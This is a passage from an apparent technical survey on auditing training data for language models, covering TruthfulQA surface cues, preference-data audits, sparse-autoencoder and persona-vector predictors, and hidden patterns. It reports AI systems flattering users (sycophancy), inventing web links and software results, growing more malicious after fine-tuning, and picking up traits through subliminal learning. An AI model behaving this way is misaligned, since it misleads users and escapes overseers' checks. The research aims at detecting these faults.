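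Namjoo and colleagues then removed pairs from TruthfulQA until the six features were almost useless. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, works as follows:

1. Fit the logistic regression and measure its AUC on held-out pairs.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the overall pattern.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the model and rescore the rest. Repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit, here 0.53.
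4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUC within the limit. Repeat until no more can return.

The score for pair i is

b_i = Σ |β_f| × |d_{i,f}|

where β_f is the model's weight for feature f, and d_{i,f} is the true answer's value minus the false answer's, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features for which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. Suppose the count of negation words has a weight of 0.8, and a pair's true answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on it than the false answer. That adds 1.2 to the pair's score. If the false answer had more negations, the feature would add nothing, because the pair would be working against the pattern.

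The procedure removed 403 pairs and restored 89, leaving 476. On these, the model's accuracy is 52.2% and its AUC is 0.528, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.503 to 0.557. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the procedure selected the pairs to lower that same AUC. Refitting after each removal was necessary to get the AUC this low. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583.

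They describe the pruning as broad, and every category kept at least one pair. But the losses were uneven, so the pruned set is a cleaner test that also covers a somewhat different mix of topics. It has 78 of the 100 pairs in the general category of misconceptions, but only six of the 22 on superstitions and one of the ten on politics.

### Testing classifiers trained on the data

To find out whether opaque models learn the surface pattern, Namjoo and colleagues built a flipped-cue test set of 131 new pairs about misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the pairs to a strict specification. The true answers have 7 to 10 words, with no negation or hedging. The false answers have 13 to 18 words, open with a negation and include one hedge. For a question about detoxing with juice, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets." The false one begins "Nothing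 cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second language model and then the researchers checked the pairs.

The researchers tested nine classifiers. Each uses a different pretrained language model to turn an answer into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA's answers uses those numbers to judge whether the answer is true. The researchers trained each classifier on all 790 pairs, on the pruned 476, and on ten random selections of 476. The random selections show whether a change comes from the pruning or just from having less data. The table gives the share of flipped pairs in which each classifier preferred the true answer. The p-values compare the full and pruned columns.

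| Language model | All 790 pairs | Random 476 | Pruned 476 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | <0.001 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% | <0.001 |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% | 0.008 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% | 0.011 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 44.4% | 63.4% | 0.286 |
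| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 0.845 |

The Llama classifier trained on the full data preferred the false answer in 96 of the 131 pairs, whereas guessing would pick it in about half. The classifier must have learned something that misled it on these pairs, and the surface features are the obvious candidate because the test set reversed them. Guessing on 131 pairs would usually score between 41% and 59%, so among the classifiers trained on the full data, only Llama and BGE-large are clearly worse than chance.

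Pruning significantly improved five of the nine classifiers. Three of those improvements would remain significant under even the strictest correction for running nine tests. The random selections did not help these five, so the smaller size of the pruned set cannot explain the improvements. This is good evidence that the surface pattern carried over to several classifiers, though not equally to all of them.

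The improvement does not mean that the classifiers learned to recognize the truth. After pruning, Llama still scored 45.0%, no better than guessing. Claude models also wrote 131 ordinary factual questions, each with a true and a false answer in no prescribed style. Pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine classifiers on these questions. The six-feature model trained on the pruned data scored 67.9% on them, higher than all nine classifiers, so the ordinary answer pairs must also contain surface clues.

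Even after training on the pruned data, the same six-feature model chose the false answer in every flipped pair. Pruning had weakened the pattern but not reversed it, and the flipped answers were extreme enough for even the weak pattern to decide every pair.

### Whether past scores were inflated

All of these classifiers were trained on TruthfulQA. Most published scores come from language models that only answered its questions, so they may never have had the chance to learn that "no" is usually right. Those scores therefore may not depend on this pattern, even though a model could exploit it.

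Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 language models on the full and pruned versions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random selections of 476 pairs had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full version, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. So the models' order barely depends on the pairs with the strongest surface clues. However, this does not rule out inflated scores, because the order would also have stayed the same if every model had gained about equally from those clues. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

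*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) reported a similar result on other multiple-choice questions. The language models it tested often chose the correct answer without seeing the question, but their rankings changed little on a second set of questions designed to reveal reliance on the options alone.

Training also greatly affects how much a model can infer from the options alone. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B chose correctly without the question 41% of the time after they fine-tuned it on the options, but only 23% when they just prompted it. The surface pattern in TruthfulQA is therefore a greater danger to people who train a truthfulness classifier on it, or put its solved examples in a prompt, than to those who use it only as a test.

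## Auditing data for fine-tuning language models

The classifiers in the TruthfulQA audit learned from answers labelled true or false, but language model developers mostly use other kinds of data. After pre-training on large amounts of text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate sample answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Paid annotators, ordinary users or other language models choose the better answer, and most datasets don't give reasons for the choices. A transparent model of the choices can suggest what the reasons were.

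### What preference training rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Both usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between two scores:

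P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds into a probability. In a reward model, r is the output of a neural network. A data surrogate can keep the same equation but make r a weighted sum of readable features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ wf × [ φf(A) − φf(B) ] )

φf(A) is the amount of feature f in answer A, such as 1 if the answer contains a table and 0 if not, and wf is the feature's weight. Both models predict the same choices, so a feature with a large weight in the surrogate is one that preference training is likely to reward.

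Even a small weight can matter. Preference training balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the ideal result of this balance:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose answers with a table beat otherwise similar answers 55% of the time, which is a weight of 0.2. If β is 0.1 and nothing else affects the reward, training multiplies the odds of a table by e², or 7.4. A model that used tables in 5% of its answers would then use them in 28%. Real training may stop well short of this, but an auditor should not dismiss a 55–45 preference as trivial.

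### Agreement with the user

An early audit of this kind concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A feature counted as +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they didn't differ.

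They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each weight. It starts by assuming that every weight is close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, so a feature gets a large weight only if the data clearly support it.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win, and so were truthful ones. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

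The regression's weights are readable, but GPT-4 produced the features. It may have rated an answer as more truthful because it seemed better overall, which would raise the regression's accuracy without explaining the annotators' choices. The regression also couldn't reliably separate the effects of beliefs that users stated and beliefs they only implied, because the two were too closely related, so Sharma and colleagues reported their combined effect.

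*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also studied the effects of optimizing models for human preferences, using the reward model behind Claude 2, which had trained partly on the audited data. In one experiment, an earlier model wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. This reduced two forms of sycophancy: changing a factual answer to suit the user, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes about poems more often and increasingly praised texts that the user claimed to like. The same reward model was therefore associated with fewer repeated mistakes about poems in one experiment and more in the other, although the two experiments started from different language models.

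Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by testing three open models after each stage of training. The table shows how often each model sided with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research.

| Model | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
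|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across these and two other tests of sycophancy, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo's largest late increase came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These are small models, and a score of 91.8% leaves little room to rise. Still, the results suggest that when an auditor finds a reward for agreement in preference data, that reward is often not the main source of sycophancy.

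A single weight for "matches the user's beliefs" combines flattering a mistaken user with agreeing with a correct one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An auditor could separate flattery from appropriate agreement by adding a feature for agreement with a false claim.

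### Features that nobody chose in advance

A regression on 23 named features can only find patterns in those features. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) applies the same idea to traits such as verbosity and politeness, and finds that users of chatbot-comparison sites did not seem to favour polite answers, unlike the annotators in two other datasets. Either analysis could miss a preference that nobody thought to test for, just as the six surface features used on TruthfulQA missed the telltale words in SNLI.

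Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead extracted the features from the data with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a fixed set. Instead of a language model's internal activity, the usual input, Movva and colleagues used text embeddings, lists of numbers with which a separate model summarizes what a text means, so their audit doesn't depend on which language model will train on the data. It works as follows:

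1. Convert both answers to embeddings and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. For each dataset it had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs with a high value of one feature, and ask it to describe how the answers differ.
4. Ask another language model to apply this description to 300 new pairs. Keep the feature only if the resulting labels correlate with its actual values.
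5. Fit a logistic regression for each remaining feature, with the difference in length as a control:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( α + βz + γℓ )

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Without ℓ, any feature common in long answers could look popular only because annotators prefer longer answers.

The table shows some of the preferences they found. The change is in an answer's chance of winning.

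| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

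LMArena collects votes from people who compare chatbots online. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a harmful request and the other often complied, and users usually voted against the refusal. A reward model trained on LMArena data learned the same preference. It picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly and retrained the reward model, it scored 46.2%, so those votes had caused much of the problem.

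Across seven datasets, the sparse features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Their advantage over guessing was about two-thirds of the reward model's, and the audit cannot detect whatever accounts for the difference. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct.

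The descriptions are interpretations too, and even an accurate one can mislead. The −34 for sustainability probably doesn't mean that annotators disliked environmentalism, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise it in all answers, including those to questions about the environment.

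The check in step 4 is easy to pass. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and a description with that correlation explains only 3% of the variation in its feature. A separate check is more reassuring. Some annotators had explained their choices, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. An auditor should still read pairs with high, medium and low values of a feature before relying on its description.

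### Predicting what a model will learn

Bhalla and colleagues tested many such predictions at once by training a language model and measuring how it changed. They used Dolci, a public collection of training data made for the OLMo 3 models. They applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B using Dolci's sample answers, then trained a sparse autoencoder on that model's internal activity. The features therefore reflect distinctions already present in the model, whereas a surrogate built from outside features can give weight to a pattern that the model barely represents. A sparse autoencoder may split one concept, such as bold text, into several features, so they grouped features that tended to be active together.

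Their main procedure looks for concepts that preference training will reward or discourage anywhere in the dataset:

1. For each pair, measure how often every feature is active in the chosen and the rejected answer.
2. Add the two measurements together, and group pairs with similar totals. The groups then depend on what the answers are about, regardless of which one won.
3. Give a feature +1 if it passes a small threshold only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. Average these scores over the features that make up a concept.
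4. For each group of pairs, subtract the concept's average score in the rest of the dataset from its average score in the group.
5. Keep the differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data, and rank them by size.
6. Train the model with DPO, then compare its answers before and after.

Suppose that in 100 pairs about dangerous requests, a refusal feature appears only in the chosen answer 10 times and only in the rejected answer 40 times. Its average score is (10 − 40)/100 = −0.30. If its average in the other pairs is +0.02, the difference is −0.32, and we would predict that training will make refusals of dangerous requests less common. We subtract the average in the other pairs because chosen answers may be longer, which would make many features look rewarded.

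A second procedure starts by grouping prompts that activate similar features. It then looks for concepts in the responses that are more strongly associated with the chosen answer for those prompts than for others. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing only dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

For the first procedure, the predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed ones (R² = 0.9). For predictions tied to particular prompts, R² was 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected a weaker match there, because many of the prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data and may hardly affect training.

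These figures are strong evidence that differences between chosen and rejected answers predict what DPO will change, at least on the prompts in the dataset. They do not show that the feature descriptions are right, because the predictions and the outcomes both come from the same sparse autoencoder. R² could be 0.9 even if every description were wrong. Testing the descriptions requires separate measures of behaviour.

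The audit showed that many chosen answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, which suggested that DPO would make the model refuse less often. As predicted, the model did worse after DPO on standard tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, and so did three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. But all four also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so training had made them more compliant in general, which is partly an improvement.

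The prompt-based procedure revealed stranger patterns. Some preference pairs rewarded flattering responses to speculative physics theories, and others rewarded adding web links to answers on sensitive topics. Both behaviours increased after DPO, and almost all the links the trained model produced were invented. The model also became more likely to write questionable fan fiction and to recognize which benchmark a question came from.

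However, general sycophancy barely changed. The model was already highly sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, much as Yang and colleagues found, and Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside physics. The tendency toward fan fiction still grew somewhat after Bhalla and colleagues removed the relevant preference pairs, so it also had a second source. The supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of such stories. An audit of one stage can therefore predict the direction of a change without identifying all the data that caused it.

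### Predictors that use the model's own activations

Bhalla and colleagues translated internal activity into named concepts. Other predictors use the activity more directly. A persona vector, a method from 2025, is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers find it by averaging the activity over answers that show the trait, doing the same for answers that don't, and subtracting. They can then score a dataset by how far its examples lie along that direction:

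score = (1/n) Σ (hi · v) / ‖v‖

Here hi is the model's activity on example i, v is the persona vector, and n is the number of examples.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models behaved more maliciously after fine-tuning when the training data shifted them further along an "evil" direction. The shift was measured from the fine-tuned model's activations, so the result is stronger evidence that the direction is linked to the trait than that the behaviour can be predicted before fine-tuning.

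Yang and colleagues used a sycophancy direction to look for the source of sycophancy in their three models. They built it from 450 questions, each paired with two answers that differed only in whether the chosen letter agreed with the user. They confirmed that pushing a model one way or the other along this direction increased or decreased its sycophancy, then used the direction to score the datasets from each training stage. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets were for supervised fine-tuning. The main directions came from the finished models, which an auditor would not have before training, but directions from the pre-trained models led to the same conclusions.

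Such scores can be hard to interpret. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of a model on different traits and measured the direction in which each copy's activity moved. About half of each movement was common to all the copies. Traits that were opposite in behaviour did not produce opposite movements, even with the shared part removed. A dataset's score for one trait may therefore partly measure the effect of fine-tuning in general, and a low score for honesty would not necessarily mean a high one for deceit.

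Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do without a trait direction. They run every training example through the untrained model, record its activity at the last word, and average the results at each layer of the network:

h = (1/n) Σ hi

They then ask the model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its activity a while it answers:

a′ = a + αh

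The coefficient α sets how strongly they apply the effect. If the model now names pandas more often, they predict that training on the data would have a similar effect. They tested this on datasets that mention none of the targets, where neither people nor language models could detect the danger. The table shows the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
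|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four targets, but only two predictions were close. On a larger model, it predicted 23.2% for pandas when the actual figure was 63.4%. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. An auditor with a new dataset would not know which value was best, so accuracy in practice is probably lower. If "best" meant the highest rate, the method could not have predicted the fall for New York, because an α of 0 gives the original rate and the highest rate cannot be below that.

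On Qwen3-14B, the method took about 450 seconds of computing to make a prediction, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for the training itself. It also responded to patterns that no list of words or topics would contain. Because it uses the model that will be trained, it can give different answers for different models. But the average is a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. An auditor learns that a dataset may make the model favour Reagan, but not which examples are responsible or what they have in common. The auditor also has to think to ask about political leaders.

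The training method can change the outcome even when the data stay the same. In an experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), fine-tuning a small set of added weights on insecure code moved a model towards a harmful persona, but fine-tuning all the model's weights on the same data did not. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* that planted false patterns often, but not always, harmed a trained model, and that none of the three training methods they compared was the most robust on every task. Any predictor, transparent or opaque, that considers only the data and the starting model would give the same forecast for every method.

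### Accidental patterns in sample answers

Supervised fine-tuning data has no rejected answers to compare, but an auditor can look for features of the prompt that predict the type of answer. Developers assemble this data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. The audit is worth doing because a model can learn to recognize the style of a dataset instead of the situation in which the behaviour is appropriate, as *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

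Claude's training data is not public, so Murray and colleagues traced similar oddities in Tülu 3, whose data is public. A language model first listed ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response. To trace a strange answer back to the data, their program found the 1,000 response attributes most similar to the strange behaviour, then counted which kinds of prompt they came from.

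Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in formal language. Of the 1,000 closest matches, 831 came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. That count alone could be misleading if such vocabulary were common throughout the data, but 85% of the about 2,000 uses of "elucidate" are in one coding dataset. An auditor could probably have found this pattern before training by fitting a logistic regression to predict from the words of each prompt whether the answer contained code.

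The researchers then tested several of these patterns on Tülu 3. One mathematics dataset used LaTeX, a typesetting code, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. Its answers often called algebra software that Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 called the software 50% more often and made up the results, which lowered its accuracy. They also rewrote logic questions in the style of a dataset with one-word answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a model trained without that dataset hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that the new style simply made the questions harder.

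They also retrained the model to test why it denied some true premises, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to correct questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" Using fewer of these examples, or adding similar questions with true premises, made the model deny true premises less often. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

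Patterns this small are easy to overlook in a dataset of 940,000 examples. Tülu 3's training data had 220 examples about the model's own identity, or 0.02% of the data, and the trained model sometimes named its developer, Ai2, as the maker of other companies' models. A rare pattern can still cause harm, particularly if almost nothing else in the data covers the same subject. As a precaution, auditors can include the source dataset as a column, as they would the hospital in medical records, and look for words or formats that occur mostly in one source.

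### Forecasting failures from a reading of the data

A language model can also read the data and estimate what will go wrong. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this on more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy. When they simply asked leading language models for a probability, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so the best model did only modestly better than guessing.

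They did better with a logistic regression on four numbers:

- how often the failure had appeared after fine-tuning weaker models on other datasets
- how coherently the data pushes a model towards this failure, as rated by a language model after another had searched the dataset and written a report
- the highest such rating for any of the 16 failures
- how often the model already chose the bad answer before fine-tuning.

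The regression's AUC was 0.801 on five stronger models and datasets that it had not trained on. Its probabilities were also better than a constant forecast, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), so lower is better. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17, while the regression scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of the constant forecast.

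A person can read the regression's four weights, but two of its inputs are a language model's judgments, much like GPT-4's labels in the study by Sharma and colleagues. The regression also relies almost entirely on the third number, the highest rating for any failure, so it has mainly learned that a dataset with one serious flaw tends to cause many kinds of failure. It is less informative about which failure to expect.

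Chen and colleagues measured the failures with multiple-choice questions, and all the fine-tuning datasets had 1,000 examples. The researchers deliberately added flaws to most of these datasets, in many cases to at least a tenth of the examples. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method would detect an accident like "elucidate", where each example looks harmless and the fault is in the combination of datasets.

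## What a clean audit can miss

An audit is clean when the auditor fits a data surrogate, reads it and finds nothing wrong. The data may still contain a fault that an opaque model will learn. A sparse GAM can hide an effect in a small group, and people often overlook faults that a plot shows clearly. Even a careful reader with a dense model can miss a pattern that involves several features, occurs in very few rows, or has no column to represent it. Some effects arise only when a particular model trains on the data.

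### Patterns in combinations of features

Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of records, each with the result of a test for an infection. Half the patients at each hospital are infected, and the test is right 90% of the time. Hospital A enters a positive result as 1 and a negative one as 0, while Hospital B does the reverse. Of the patients with a 1, half come from Hospital A, where 90% of them are infected, and half from Hospital B, where 10% are. Overall, 50% of patients with a 1 are infected, the same as for patients with a 0. The curve for the test result is therefore flat, and so is the curve for the hospital.

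This is an exclusive-or pattern, in which the label depends on whether two features match. A pair term shows it as log-odds of about +2.2 in two squares of the heat map and −2.2 in the other two. An optimal tree also captures it. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a four-leaf tree scores 0.14 (0.10 for error plus 0.04 for leaves), which is better than the 0.51 for a single leaf. A greedy tree may stop before its first split, because neither feature reduces the error by itself.

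The curves are completely flat only because the numbers balance. If Hospital A supplied 70% of the records, 66% of patients with a test result of 1 would be infected, compared with 34% of patients with a 0. The curve for the test result would then run from −0.66 to +0.66. But an auditor might not find this suspicious, because a moderately useful test would produce a similar curve.

Pair terms cannot capture an interaction among three features. Suppose both hospitals reversed their coding halfway through the study. The meaning of a 1 now depends on the hospital and the date. The infection rate is 50% for every combination of values of any two of the three features, so all three heat maps are blank. A tree needs eight leaves to express this pattern, called three-way parity. A program could check every set of three features in the pneumonia records, since 46 features form only 15,180 sets, but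 the 3,956 features of the readmission model form about 10 billion.

The auditor may still get a warning from the opaque model's accuracy. In this example, a network could reach 90% while a GAM with pair terms stayed at 50%. A gap that large means the network has learned a pattern the GAM cannot express, though that pattern may be legitimate. Fitting a separate GAM for each hospital and period would reveal the reversed coding.

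The same problem affects partial-input baselines. The code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI's sentence pairs form a three-label version of exclusive-or, with the premise's code words as the rows of the table and the hypothesis's as the columns.

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

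Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither word alone helps predict the label. A simpler variant copies each example three times, gives each copy a different label, and replaces the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, even though the answer is written in the premise.

Feng and colleagues also cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset. Its creators selected wrong answers that a group of simple classifiers, some given only part of the input, could not spot. BERT, a stronger language model that received the full input, solved it easily. Some of BERT's success may have been real skill, but the filtering could not guarantee that.

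### Patterns in very few rows

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 rows and two equally common labels. An unusual word appears in 50 rows, all of them positive. If nothing else in those rows helps predict the label, a model would guess about 25 of them correctly. If it learns to associate the word with the positive label, it gets all 50 right, which raises its overall accuracy by about 25 in 100,000, or 0.025 percentage points.

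This gain would be too small to notice in a test score. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error on 20,000 test rows is about 0.28 percentage points, 11 times the gain. A rule list with a penalty of 0.01 could not include the word either, since each rule would have to apply to at least 1,000 rows. Word counts can also miss the pattern if they are smoothed. Adding 100 to every count, as one of the SNLI audits did, would turn counts of 50 and 0 into 150 and 100, so only 60% of the rows with the word would seem to be positive.

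Yet a program that looks for the pattern can easily detect it. If an auditor tests 10,000 words and corrects strictly for the number of tests, a word needs to appear only 19 times, always with the same label, to stand out from chance. Testing 100 million pairs of words raises the minimum to 32 appearances. Interpreting the resulting list is harder, because many rare words predict a label for good reasons.

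Rare patterns are worth this effort because language models can learn them. Tülu 3 apparently learned from the examples about its own identity, which made up an even smaller share of its data than the 50 rows do here. A rare cue is also more dangerous if someone can add it to an input on purpose.

### Race in medical images

A surrogate cannot use a signal that no column records. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The networks did this well, even on images from other hospitals, though radiologists generally considered it almost impossible. The researchers then tried to predict race from facts that a person could read.

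| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

An auditor with only the first four rows would have had little reason to expect the last one. Gichoya and colleagues went on to alter the chest X-rays, or restrict which ones they used, to find out where the signal was:

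- When they dimmed the brightest pixels, which removes information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.960 on one dataset and 0.945 on another.
- Among patients with no sign of disease, it was between 0.91 and 0.95.
- When they filtered out the large shapes and kept the fine texture, networks still did well on images with no recognizable anatomy.
- At 160 by 160 pixels, the AUC was above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was better than chance.
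- Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also did well.
- Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives results for X-rays divided into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one square scored 0.87 or 0.88 with a square from the top row, but 0.60 with the bottom middle square. By these figures, only the top-row squares were nearly as good as the whole image, although the published paper says that a single square is nearly as good in most cases.

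None of these tests identified the signal. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether it was in the shades of grey instead of the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that counting the pixels of each shade is enough to identify race. They add that later work found recording conditions, such as the patient's position, to be a major contributor. Pixel counts fit easily into a table, so a transparent model might have found the signal if someone had thought to include them.

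*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from known differences between patient groups. An audit of the readable columns might have revealed most of that signal.

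Whether networks trained to diagnose disease use race is a separate question. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to predict race from its internal activity, which gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. When Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test with stricter data selection and a test set balanced by race and disease, the AUC was only 0.64. They also cite work in which networks trained to detect a single disease contained about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests that the diagnostic networks used race very little, if at all. However, Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that MIT researchers found diagnostic models that seem to use race, gender and age as shortcuts.

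An auditor worried about race should therefore train a second opaque model to predict race from the raw images. If it succeeds, the auditor still has to test whether the diagnostic model relies on race.

### Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment

With medical images, the signal is at least related to the patient. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

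1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as owls.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the numbers without the instruction.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It often names the teacher's.

A data surrogate might detect that the teacher's numbers differ slightly from ordinary ones, but nothing in it would suggest owls to a reader.

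The effect also depends on the student's training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its weights and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small set of added weights. Each figure comes from the learning rate that produced the strongest preference for that method.

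More varied data also strengthened the effect, so a trial run on a small sample may look safe when the full dataset is not. Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model. In a related method, the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes any mention of the trait. The filtered data can influence other kinds of model, but it often retains traces that people and language models can spot.

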